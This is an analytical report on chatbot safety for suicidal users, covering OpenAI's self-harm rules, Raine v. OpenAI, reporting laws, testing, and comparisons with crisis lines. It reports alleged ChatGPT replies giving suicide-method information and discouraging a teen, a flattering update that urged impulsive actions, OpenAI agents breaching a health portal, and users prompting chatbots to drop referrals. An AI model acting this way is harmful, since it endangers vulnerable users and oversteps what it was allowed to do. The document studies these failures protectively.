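### OpenAI's self-harm rules and *Raine v. OpenAI*

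Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. Much of the case depends on how those rules changed and whether they governed the model's behavior.

The earliest rules at issue are guidelines from July 2022. Fortune (2023) reported their existence long before the lawsuit. They called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Raines' lawyers read this as a ban on discussing suicide at all. The quoted wording is narrower, since someone who writes that they want to die isn't requesting content that promotes self-harm.

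OpenAI also describes its training differently. In a post published the day the Raines sued, it wrote that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive, empathic language. If so, its models were already meant to do more than flatly refuse people in distress over a year before the change the family objects to.

OpenAI released the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The spec told models to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". TIME reported that the same guidance prohibited encouraging self-harm. OpenAI called the document a draft that it had not yet used in that form, although parts came from instructions already used in training. So the publication date doesn't show when, or whether,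 the new wording changed GPT-4o's behavior.

In February 2025, OpenAI placed self-harm in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines describe this as a downgrade, because the section on disallowed content no longer listed suicide. The rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI also expanded the guidance on mental health, telling the model to explore what users were experiencing and to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". OpenAI acknowledged in this version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

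The October 2025 version extended the self-harm section to cover possible signs of delusions and mania. OpenAI has since added principles for users under 18, with extra care around suicide, and had the American Psychological Association review an early draft. OpenAI says it has also trained ChatGPT to become more cautious as warning signs build up, including across separate conversations. That addresses one of the family's main complaints, that the model treated each request as innocent despite months of evidence. The October 2026 revision reorganized the whole document, though Mowshowitz, comparing the versions, found that it kept much of the earlier philosophy.

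### Allegations, replies and findings

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from feeling that he owed his parents his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never stopped a conversation. According to their allegations, the systems gave a photograph he sent on his last night a risk score of 0%.

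OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals don't rule out that the model also gave him harmful information. OpenAI had acknowledged in its August 2025 post that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

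According to TIME, the family's lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Among the four kinds of error, that would be misconduct by the company, rather than a bad policy adopted in good faith or a model's failure to follow a reasonable policy.

The lawyers argue that ChatGPT's replies followed the February 2025 rules exactly, by acknowledging Adam's feelings, reassuring him and continuing the conversation. But telling a suicidal teenager that he doesn't owe anyone his survival breaks the rule against normalizing harmful behavior. If the quotations are accurate, at least part of the failure lay in the model's training. The family's argument about gaps in the policy is stronger. A 988 counselor also stays with a suicidal caller, but does so to assess the danger and send someone if necessary. OpenAI's rules required the model to stay without requiring a similar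 assessment, and the company's flags allegedly brought in nobody else.

The Raines want OpenAI to restore a categorical refusal. On a crisis line, hanging up on a suicidal caller would be a serious fault, and the experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that a model with a protocol to follow can do much better than refuse.

No court has yet found OpenAI liable for Adam's death. A California judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among related cases against the company. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the state's Judicial Council has since grouped these cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in San Francisco Superior Court. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pursuing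 their claims on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly over its claims that its products were safe, and four more individuals or families filed suits in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count nine states with similar cases, including Florida, which sued in June. These suits also contain allegations not yet tested at trial.

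The Raines say that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices. OpenAI had his conversations but may have had no way of learning that he had died. Like a crisis line, a developer may see only that someone has stopped writing, which usually doesn't mean anything is wrong. Families' lawsuits have therefore supplied some of the missing information about outcomes.

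### Reporting incidents

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, gives regulators some information without a lawsuit. It covers companion chatbots, defined broadly as systems with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

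Starting July 1, 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information about users, and the office will publish data from them.

The annual report that SB 243 requires covers activity more than mistakes. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the software has become better at detecting them, or that it now shows a hotline number to anyone who mentions a bad day. The report doesn't have to include users the system missed or replies that broke the operator's own protocol. A crisis line that reported only its number of dispatches would leave the same gaps. But SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages,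 so individual failures may still become public in court.

Other laws require reports of particular incidents but have a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, signed two weeks before SB 243, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws mainly cover catastrophic risks and loss of control, so a harmful conversation with one suicidal user would not normally qualify.

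By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publication lets other developers test for the same faults, but it can come late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

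Publishing can also create legal risk. Bernard and Hendrix found that the state attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about its agents, and Iowa has added a separate claim over how the company tests those agents. A company that sees its disclosures quoted in lawsuits has a reason to disclose less, much as a counselor who expects punishment may say less in a review. Mandatory reporting reduces that problem because companies can then be penalized for staying silent too. A similar duty for serious mental health failures could require developers to report what the user was seeking, which safeguard failed and what they changed, while keeping the conversation itself confidential.

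### Retraining every conversation at once

A mistake in retraining a crisis-line volunteer affects that volunteer's callers, while a mistake in retraining a model may affect every user at once. Good corrections can spread just as quickly, whereas a center might need months to teach all its volunteers to ask a missing question. But if a volunteer learns the wrong lesson, colleagues with different habits can notice. A developer can't compare a retrained model with an unchanged one in this way unless it keeps the old version running.

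A model that misjudges one conversation will probably misjudge many similar ones, so even an understandable error needs to be corrected. Retraining is not always the right correction, because the specification may be wrong or the product may give the model no one to ask for help. Withdrawing a model or an update removes it for everyone, including the users it was helping.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It had no test specifically for flattery in new releases. The Raines quote OpenAI's apology as evidence, but the update came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it can't have caused the replies he received.

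Developers use regression tests to catch this kind of damage. They run a new version through cases the old one handled and check that it still handles them. Testing only the repaired fault is not enough. Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations with suicidal users, 200 contain explicit statements and 800 only indirect signs. An update raises the share of good replies to explicit statements from 90% to 98%, but lowers it for indirect signs from 80% to 77%.

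| | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements (200) | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect signs (800) | 160 | 184 |
| Total | 180 | 188 |

A developer who tested only explicit statements would report that failures had fallen by 80%, even though more users would get a bad reply. Small tests could also miss the damage. With 100 separate test conversations per version, the random error would be about six percentage points, which is too large to detect a three-point drop reliably. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 2,900 conversations per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones.

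Test conversations also need to be as long as real ones. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions in a test of single prompts but 73.5% in a later test of multi-turn conversations. The second test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference, but a developer that ran only the first test would not have seen the failures.

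OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, alongside its older tests for suicide and self-harm. Developers should also add test cases after each serious incident, in several versions so that a model can't pass by learning one conversation. They can write new scenarios for this without reusing a dead user's words. The tests should include conversations in which nothing is wrong, because a model newly trained to detect danger may begin to flag danger where there is none.

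No set of tests will cover everything that users write. A developer can limit the remaining risk by giving an update to a small share of users first, having people review a sample of its sensitive conversations, and keeping the previous version ready. If the new version does worse, the developer can restore the old one within hours, but a trainer can't undo a volunteer's bad habit that quickly.

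## Repeat callers, memory and dependence

Crisis-line responders learn to help a stranger through one bad evening, but some callers come back for years. A line can handle every call well and still fail someone who calls every night. AI assistants also have users who return night after night, and those users don't have to wait in a queue.

### Why frequent callers are hard to help

Samaritans built its service for one-off support. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024) explains that its phone system sends each call to the next free volunteer anywhere in the country. Callers get through faster, but someone who rings 30 times may speak to 30 volunteers, none of whom can tell whether the caller is doing worse than last week.

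Crisis lines have no agreed definition of a frequent caller. *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis) reports that 3% of callers to Australia's Lifeline rang at least 20 times a month and made 60% of all calls. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024) reports a smaller share in the US, where 185 callers, or 0.2% of the total, rang the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline 30 or more times in October 2020 and made 7% of calls. Some of the 185 may each have been several people, because certain internet phone services route all their users' calls through one number.

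The limited research on frequent callers suggests that they are often lonely and often have serious health problems, and that they are at least as likely to be suicidal as other callers. Even so, responders sometimes suspect them of being bored or manipulative. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026) describes three patterns of calling. Reactive callers ring after something upsets them, support-seeking callers ring because they have no other emotional support, and dependent callers ring out of habit. These categories come from only 19 interviews, but they suggest that two people who call equally often may need different help.

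Mishara and Côté also studied the first and last calls that 105 frequent callers made to the US network in one month. The callers' reasons for calling and their emotions did not differ significantly between the two calls. Counselors expressed no empathy in 47% of the calls and focused on the day's problem and what the caller would do after hanging up. That approach suits an acute crisis but offers little to someone who has had the same problem for ten years.

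### Ten ways of responding

Mishara and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and collected ten recommendations from them.

| Response | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the caller to stop | Frees the line for others | May abandon someone at risk |
| Limit the number and length of calls | Frees the line and may help callers control their calling | May also leave callers without help |
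| Assign one responder | Consistent help | May foster dependence |
| Write a plan that all responders follow | Consistent help from anyone | Takes staff time |
| Call the person at regular times | Relieves the line and adds continuity | Help may be missing when the person needs it most |
| Involve family and friends | They are around more often | Some callers have nobody willing |
| Offer brief structured treatment | May reduce anxiety and depression | Comes close to psychotherapy |
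| Carry on as before when staff are free | Costs nothing extra | Leaves responders frustrated |
| Give responders regular supervision | Eases frustration and may improve help | May not reduce calls |
| Use paid staff | More continuity | Costs more, with no evidence that callers benefit |

The review found too little evidence to recommend any of them over the others. Only nine of the 27 studies clearly looked at people who called at least eight times a month. Nine others counted anyone who had called more than once, and the rest gave no clear definition.

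*Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) found that researchers had tested two of the strategies, limiting calls and assigning one responder. Both showed promise in reducing the number or length of calls and, to a lesser extent, callers' suicidality, but the studies had serious weaknesses. A drop in calls is also hard to interpret, because the caller may have recovered or given up. Mishara and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated on reducing calls and rarely checked whether callers got better.

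Experts disagree even about letting callers choose a familiar responder. Mishara and Côté would allow it where feasible. The 988 Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020, updated 2024) advises against transferring callers to a favorite counselor because this may reinforce frequent calling.

### Samaritans' limits and the complaints about them

Samaritans restricts a phone number after 100 calls or 20 hours of conversation in any 30-day period, according to its *I have been restricted from calling*. At the average call length Turkington and colleagues found, 20 hours is about 72 calls, so most people would reach the time limit first. A restricted caller hears a recorded message asking them to leave a voicemail for the Caller Support Team. A staff member calls back to ask why they are calling more, suggest other services and discuss a support plan. The restriction lasts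 30 days if the two never speak or if staff still think it is necessary. Samaritans has separate, longer bans for abusive callers.

Samaritans says publicly, in *Contact a Samaritan*, that it limits very frequent calls so that as many people as possible can get support. It gave a caller, Helen Timson, a second reason by email, which was that frequent or long calls may increase a person's dependence on the service. It added that an early conversation may reduce this risk. Sharland (2024) quotes the emails at length in *The Samaritans are blocking people's telephone numbers if they call too much*, an article in the left-wing outlet The Canary that is openly hostile to the policy but includes the charity's reply.

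Timson, who has complex post-traumatic stress disorder, learned of the limit from the recorded message. The team she had to contact worked only weekday office hours. Samaritans told her its phone system could not warn callers in advance. It offered her calls at agreed times, an arrangement under which it asks people not to ring the helpline themselves. According to Hunt, in *The Samaritans*, she refused because her needs were unpredictable and said she would never call again. Timson's mother had recently died, so her calls may have reflected a bad month more than a lasting habit.

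Other callers told similar stories online. One used up her 100 calls because she kept losing her phone signal and having to ring back. When Hunt wrote, the policy was hard to find on the charity's website, where it appeared under a heading about abusive behavior. Samaritans now publishes the thresholds, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the one about losing support without warning.

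988 centers are not allowed to block anyone. They may set limits, but 988 Lifeline wants the limits to benefit the caller as well as the center, and wants staff to agree on them with the caller where possible. *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers* (Cahan, 2023) describes a Wisconsin center that limited some frequent callers to 20 minutes a call and others to three calls over a set period. The center's manager said the limits might help callers learn to manage by themselves. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Cahan he knew of no evidence that restricting crisis services leads to good outcomes, though he accepted that scarce resources may force some rationing.

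LifeLine International rejects punitive denial of service and discretionary limits, but warns that unmanaged frequent calling can harm the caller. It recommends telling callers frankly about their calling pattern and exploring it with them. Samaritans can do this in a callback, but only after the caller has lost access.

### Emotional reliance on an assistant

An assistant is available all night and never tires of a subject. If it remembers earlier conversations, the user can continue from the last one, whereas a Samaritans caller usually has to start again. These qualities make it useful to someone with a long-term problem but may also make it easier to become dependent on.

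OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance, which it describes as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The definition does not include frequency of use, so someone who chats every day and sees friends every weekend would not meet it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

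OpenAI has since begun testing models in long simulated conversations, in which another model plays the user and adapts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, down from 98.9% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers the two results comparable and saw no increase in undesirable replies in its live experiments.

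A small difference per reply can still matter over a long conversation. If each reply had the same independent chance of complying, the chance that 50 replies in a row all complied would be:

*older model: 0.989⁵⁰ ≈ 58%*

*GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961⁵⁰ ≈ 14%*

OpenAI does not want GPT-6 Astra to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. These results do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases and real failures probably cluster in certain conversations.

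These tests measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user. A model could encourage friendships in every reply while the user sees less and less of their friends.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Like OpenAI's definition, this guidance depends on the assistant's place in the person's life, which is hard to judge from a single conversation.

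### Linking signs over time

For cases of acute danger, OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress. It also added safety summaries to carry those signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these summaries as short factual notes written by a separate model. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

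In OpenAI's difficult internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether users can read or correct the summaries. At Samaritans, by contrast, callers help write their support plans and can have a copy, and the charity asks for consent before storing extra information.

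Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI does not intend them as a general memory, which limits how much private detail the system keeps. But someone slowly withdrawing from friends may never say anything that triggers a summary.

### Thirty nights

Suppose a woman whose relationship has just ended talks for half an hour every night for a month. She finishes each conversation calmer than the night before. In the first week she mentions her sister, two colleagues and a running club, but by the fourth week she mentions nobody. The responses below are inferences from each service's general practice.

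At Samaritans, she would have used 15 hours and 30 calls, which is below both limits. If she had talked for 40 minutes a night, she would have reached 20 hours on the last night. Either way, the system would be counting her calls and minutes, which don't show that she has stopped seeing her sister. Each volunteer would probably hear a caller who was coping fairly well, and almost none would have heard both her first call and her last.

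A 988 counselor might recognize a repeat caller's voice or find a note about her. The counselor would still ask about suicide, as the network requires on every contact. The counselor could also ask whether the caller had tried the steps she planned on the last call. The center could offer scheduled follow-up calls or, with her consent, contact her therapist. If the center wrote a shared plan for her, it could include a reminder for counselors to ask whom she had seen that week.

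A peer supporter who spoke to her regularly might notice the missing names without notes. A peer who had also withdrawn after a breakup could tell her so and help her work out what to write to her sister. Cahan reports a proposal to have peer supporters staff lines specifically for frequent callers. The risk is that she talks to the peer in place of the people she has withdrawn from.

An assistant with access to all 30 conversations has the most complete record, but it could misread that record badly if it judged each night separately, because every conversation would look like a success. It would have to compare the first week with the fourth, and even then it should ask before drawing a conclusion. She may have stopped mentioning that she misses her sister because her sister is staying with her.

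The assistant could mention that she used to talk about her sister and the running club, and ask how things are with them now. If she says she has stopped seeing people, it could ask what makes it hard, help her choose one small step, and ask about it the next night. In one of OpenAI's sample replies to a user who prefers talking to AI, the model says it is there to add to the support the user gets from people, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That question is a good start, but giving the same reply every night would soon become as useless as repeating a hotline number. The assistant should also ask about suicide if her isolation comes with hopelessness, however calm she sounds.

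### Should an assistant have time limits?

Samaritans' argument about access depends on volunteers' time being scarce. A volunteer who spends 20 hours with one caller can't spend them with anyone else, and a person in danger may be waiting. An assistant can talk with many people at once, so one user's long conversation rarely keeps another user out. A developer may still cap free use to save money, but it should not present that cap as protection for the user.

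The argument about dependence holds even when no one else is waiting, because nightly conversations could still be replacing the woman's friends. The concern may be more serious for an assistant, which always answers at once, whereas crisis-line callers get some breaks because volunteers end their shifts and lines are busy. A developer that earns more when people use its product more also has less reason than a charity to question heavy use.

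This doesn't mean a developer should copy the 20-hour limit. The evidence that limits help callers is weak, and a fixed limit applies equally to someone in the worst month of grief and someone who has called heavily for years. Some heavy use also ends on its own. Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers rang fewer than 30 times the next month, although limits explained some of that drop. A user locked out at 3 a.m. might call her sister, but she might also open another chatbot with weaker safeguards, or talk to nobody.

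OpenAI already shows gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The woman in the example would probably never see one, because each of her conversations lasts only half an hour. A better trigger would combine frequent emotional conversations over several weeks with signs that the user's other relationships are shrinking.

The response to that trigger could borrow from Samaritans' support plans but omit the initial block. The assistant would raise the pattern openly and ask whether the user is happy with it. They might agree that the user will message a friend before opening the app, much as 988 counselors agree with some non-suicidal callers on steps to try before calling again. If the user chose a time limit, the assistant could help them keep it, but would still answer if they were in danger. To find out whether this works, a developer would have to ask users months later how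 they are and whom they see, because a fall in usage wouldn't show whether they were better off.

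## Does the comparison hold for a system with a billion users?

Crisis lines give each responder someone to consult, and they review some of the calls afterward. An AI assistant always has time for a user, but its developer may not have enough people to supervise it this way. Whether the developer could do so depends partly on how many of its users are in danger.

The case for copying crisis lines rests on four claims. The wording here is a reconstruction, not a quotation from either side.

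1. Crisis lines make it acceptably safe for people without a clinical license to talk with callers in danger.
2. Their rules, training and supervision are the reason.
3. An AI assistant is in a relevantly similar position.
4. Its developer can reproduce the conditions that make lay response safe.

If all four are true, a developer that adopts crisis-line practices should get an acceptably safe assistant. If any of them is false, the practices may still be worth copying, but the record of crisis lines no longer shows that the result is safe.

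### How well crisis lines work

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* covers 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. The reviewers rated 80% of them at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Only two were randomized trials. One was the ASIST trial, and the other tested programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men but had many dropouts. Neither compared callers with similar people who had no line to call, which a direct test of crisis lines would require.

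Most callers seem to end a call feeling the same or better. In Quebec, researchers who listened to calls judged that the caller's suicidal urgency fell in 16% of them, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 7.8%. But many studies left out callers at imminent risk, so there is less evidence about the people for whom safety matters most.

In the one study at low risk of bias, users of a helpline for older people in Hong Kong died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the city's older population. This doesn't show that the service harmed anyone, because people at greater risk are more likely to use a helpline. For the same reason, researchers can't judge a crisis line by comparing its callers with everybody else.

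AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study in which Patel and colleagues used earlier death records to forecast suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34, then counted the deaths between July 2022, when 988 launched, and December 2024. There were 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 forecast. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where answered calls had risen most, compared with 10.6% in the ten where they had risen least. England, which had no comparable launch, had no similar fall in suicides.

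The comparison between states supports 988, but it also suggests that other factors were involved. Calls rose by 146% in the first group of states and by 24% in the second. A straight line through the two groups' results would put deaths about 9% below the forecast in a state where calls had not risen. Most of the 11% may have other causes, such as wider mental health services or a forecast that was too high. 988 could also have saved lives through texts, chats and better-funded centers, which a count of calls leaves out.

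This evidence supports a modest version of the safety claim. Callers usually end a contact no worse off than they began it, and the death records are encouraging. But nobody knows how many lives crisis lines save, or how often they fail the callers in the most danger.

### What the rules contribute

Crisis lines might help because of their rules and training, or simply because a kind stranger answers the phone at night. If it's the stranger who helps, a developer can't reproduce that help by copying the rules.

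Some of the benefit seems to come from teachable skills. In the ASIST trial, trained counselors had 46% higher odds than untrained ones of exploring callers' reasons for living, and 65% higher odds of exploring their mixed feelings about dying. RAND researchers listened to calls at ten California centers and found that counselors at centers in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at the others. Callers' distress was also more likely to fall at the network's centers. Those centers follow common rules, but they may also have had more money or different callers.

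Support from untrained people seems less reliable. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, distress generally fell, except on a moderated Dutch forum where people with suicidal thoughts wrote to one another. Of 106 users who answered a survey, 35% felt better afterward, 53% no different and 12% worse. Nobody on the forum had a responder's training or limited role, but a forum differs from a phone call in many other ways that could also explain the result.

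The rules probably do more to prevent harm than to produce the benefit. Mishara and colleagues monitored US calls before the network had common standards, and twice they had to start an emergency rescue themselves because the responder had not.

None of these studies separates the effect of the rules from the effect of talking to a person. If callers feel better mainly because a person has chosen to listen, an AI assistant could follow every rule and still help less than a volunteer.

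### People who did not call a crisis line

Everyone in the crisis-line studies had contacted a service for people in distress. Someone who opens an assistant to fix a job application may react very differently to the same questions.

In Saltz and Leibowicz's model, people reach psychiatric care by recognizing the problem, disclosing it, getting a referral and gaining access to a service, and they can drop out at any stage. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A person who calls a crisis line has usually recognized the problem and is ready to talk about it. An assistant may meet people before they recognize the problem or are ready to talk about it, so it could reach people whom crisis lines miss, but the crisis-line studies offer little guidance on how to do so.

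An assistant also does tasks other than conversation, such as editing. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old whose death NPR reported, used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. In an interview with Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside recounts that Rottenberg's mother later learned she had asked it to improve the note she left for her family. Crisis-line volunteers only talk with callers, so a center doesn't need a rule about editing. A behavior specification has to cover danger that appears during an ordinary task, including when the model should stop the task and respond to the person.

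Users can also change the assistant's role. Whiteside says suicidal people share instructions online for creating AI therapists that won't refer them to anyone else. A caller can ask a Samaritans volunteer to act as a therapist, but the volunteer's role stays the same because the charity sets it.

Some users who sound suicidal are in no danger, such as novelists writing dialogue, or journalists and researchers posing as people in crisis to see what a model will do. Crisis lines get false calls too. In a Dutch survey, *How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line?* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2021), about a fifth of volunteers said they regularly or often had callers with sexual intentions. But a hoax caller reaches one volunteer at a time, while someone testing an assistant can try thousands of variations on the same model.

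The model can't simply treat suspicious users as testers. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who was suicidal when he gave a chatbot an innocent explanation for dangerous questions. If the model responds to the possible distress and withholds dangerous information either way, it doesn't have to decide whether the explanation is true. A novelist may find that annoying, but mistaking a suicidal person for a novelist would be far worse.

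### Knowing what help exists

A 988 center has to know which crisis teams serve its area. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to findahelpline.com, an international directory, everywhere else. A directory is much less useful to someone in a town with one overstretched clinic and no crisis line in their language. Saltz and Leibowicz report that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, yet most of the research and resources they drew on were in English and came from the United States.

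Services also change. The US government closed 988's specialized service for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025. The following April, the health secretary told a senator he was working to restore it (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). A model that relied on older training data could have sent a frightened teenager to the closed service. Developers can fix this with a current database of services, but they need people in each country to keep it accurate.

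### How many users, and how many reviewers?

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and 1.2 billion in September. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The calculations below are only illustrations, because that estimate is almost a year older than the latest user count and OpenAI warned that it could change materially.

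*1.2 billion × 0.15% = 1.8 million people a week*

Shastri reports that the US government expects 988 to receive 11 million contacts in a year, or about 212,000 a week. ChatGPT's figure is more than eight times as high, although it covers the whole world and counts people instead of contacts.

Suppose that 2% of those 1.8 million people need a human review, which is roughly the share of 988 calls on which counselors send emergency services, and that each review takes an hour:

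*1.8 million × 2% × 1 hour = 36,000 hours a week*

*36,000 hours ÷ 40 hours per reviewer = 900 full-time reviewers*

Those 900 reviewers would equal the counseling staff of 45 typical 988 centers, but a company of OpenAI's size could hire them. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $90 million a year, compared with the $534.6 million the US government has requested for 988. However, 2% may be too low for a group that already shows signs of planning. At 10%, the developer would need 4,500 reviewers.

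Having a human talk with all 1.8 million people would cost far more. The federal request comes to about $49 per expected 988 contact. At that price, one conversation a week with each person would cost about $4.5 billion a year.

Current staffing seems to be much smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a "small team" that reviews possible alerts and handles only adults who have named a contact. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that looks through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

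The figure of 900 also depends on some method having already identified the right people to review. A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of users who show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and clear 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity).

| Users in one week | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million with signs of planning | 1.71 million | 0.09 million |
| 1,198.2 million without | 5.99 million | 1,192.21 million |
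| Total | 7.70 million | 1,192.30 million |

Only 22% of the flagged users would show signs of planning. If reviewers spent only five minutes on each flag, the developer would need about 16,000 of them and would still miss 90,000 people.

A second automated check could remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 98% of users flagged by both would really show signs of planning. But a second model from the same developer would probably misclassify many of the same conversations, so the improvement would be smaller.

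Even a correct flag doesn't show whether someone is about to act. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, cofounder of the Los Angeles center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If those deaths were spread evenly over two years, about one high-risk person in 3,000 would die in any given week. A crisis counselor can ask the caller what has changed tonight. A reviewer reading a transcript has to guess, unless the product lets the reviewer join the conversation or the model has already asked.

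### The same mistake in every conversation

The 988 network's uneven rates of emergency dispatch show that crisis-line practice varies more than it should. One benefit of this variation is that a bad habit at one center usually stays there. An assistant's users all talk to copies of the same few models, so a bad habit in one model can reach all of its users.

If each volunteer had a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous habit, and 1.8 million people were spread across thousands of volunteers, about 180,000 people would encounter the habit. If they all used one new model with the same 10% chance of having it, there would be a 90% chance that none of them would encounter it and a 10% chance that all of them would. The average number of people affected is the same, but the worst outcome with one model would affect about ten times as many people.

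Trying again is also less useful with an AI model, because someone who starts a new chat gets the same model, while a caller who reaches one bad volunteer has only a 10% chance of reaching another.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a shared error of this kind. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

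A developer could reduce this risk by using a different company's model to check its own. The developer could also let users reach a human who hasn't seen the model's assessment yet, since a reviewer who has already read "low risk" may repeat the model's mistake.

### Who gains when the conversation continues

A developer may earn more when users spend more time with its product, while a volunteer has no financial reason to prolong a call. This difference affects how to judge an invitation to keep talking. Judd and colleagues faulted models for not inviting a suicidal user to keep talking, but when the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026, it criticized the product for encouraging teens to stay.

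The nonprofit rated the product an "unacceptable risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Its testers posed as teenagers in crisis and found cues to keep chatting "pervasive even in crisis situations". The teen version had dropped most of the follow-up questions chatbots use to prolong conversations, but other prompts to continue remained. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers another complaint, that the safeguards did not warn parents when they should have.

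Judd and colleagues and Common Sense Media could both be right. An invitation to continue is good when the model uses the extra time to learn how much danger the user is in or to help them reach someone, but bad when the conversation accomplishes nothing and delays other help. A grader that only checks for an invitation can't distinguish these cases, so it would have to check what happens in the next few messages.

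Commercial pressure can also affect which safeguards a company builds. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. It also says that a study of heavy users led safety researchers to suggest break reminders, though they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

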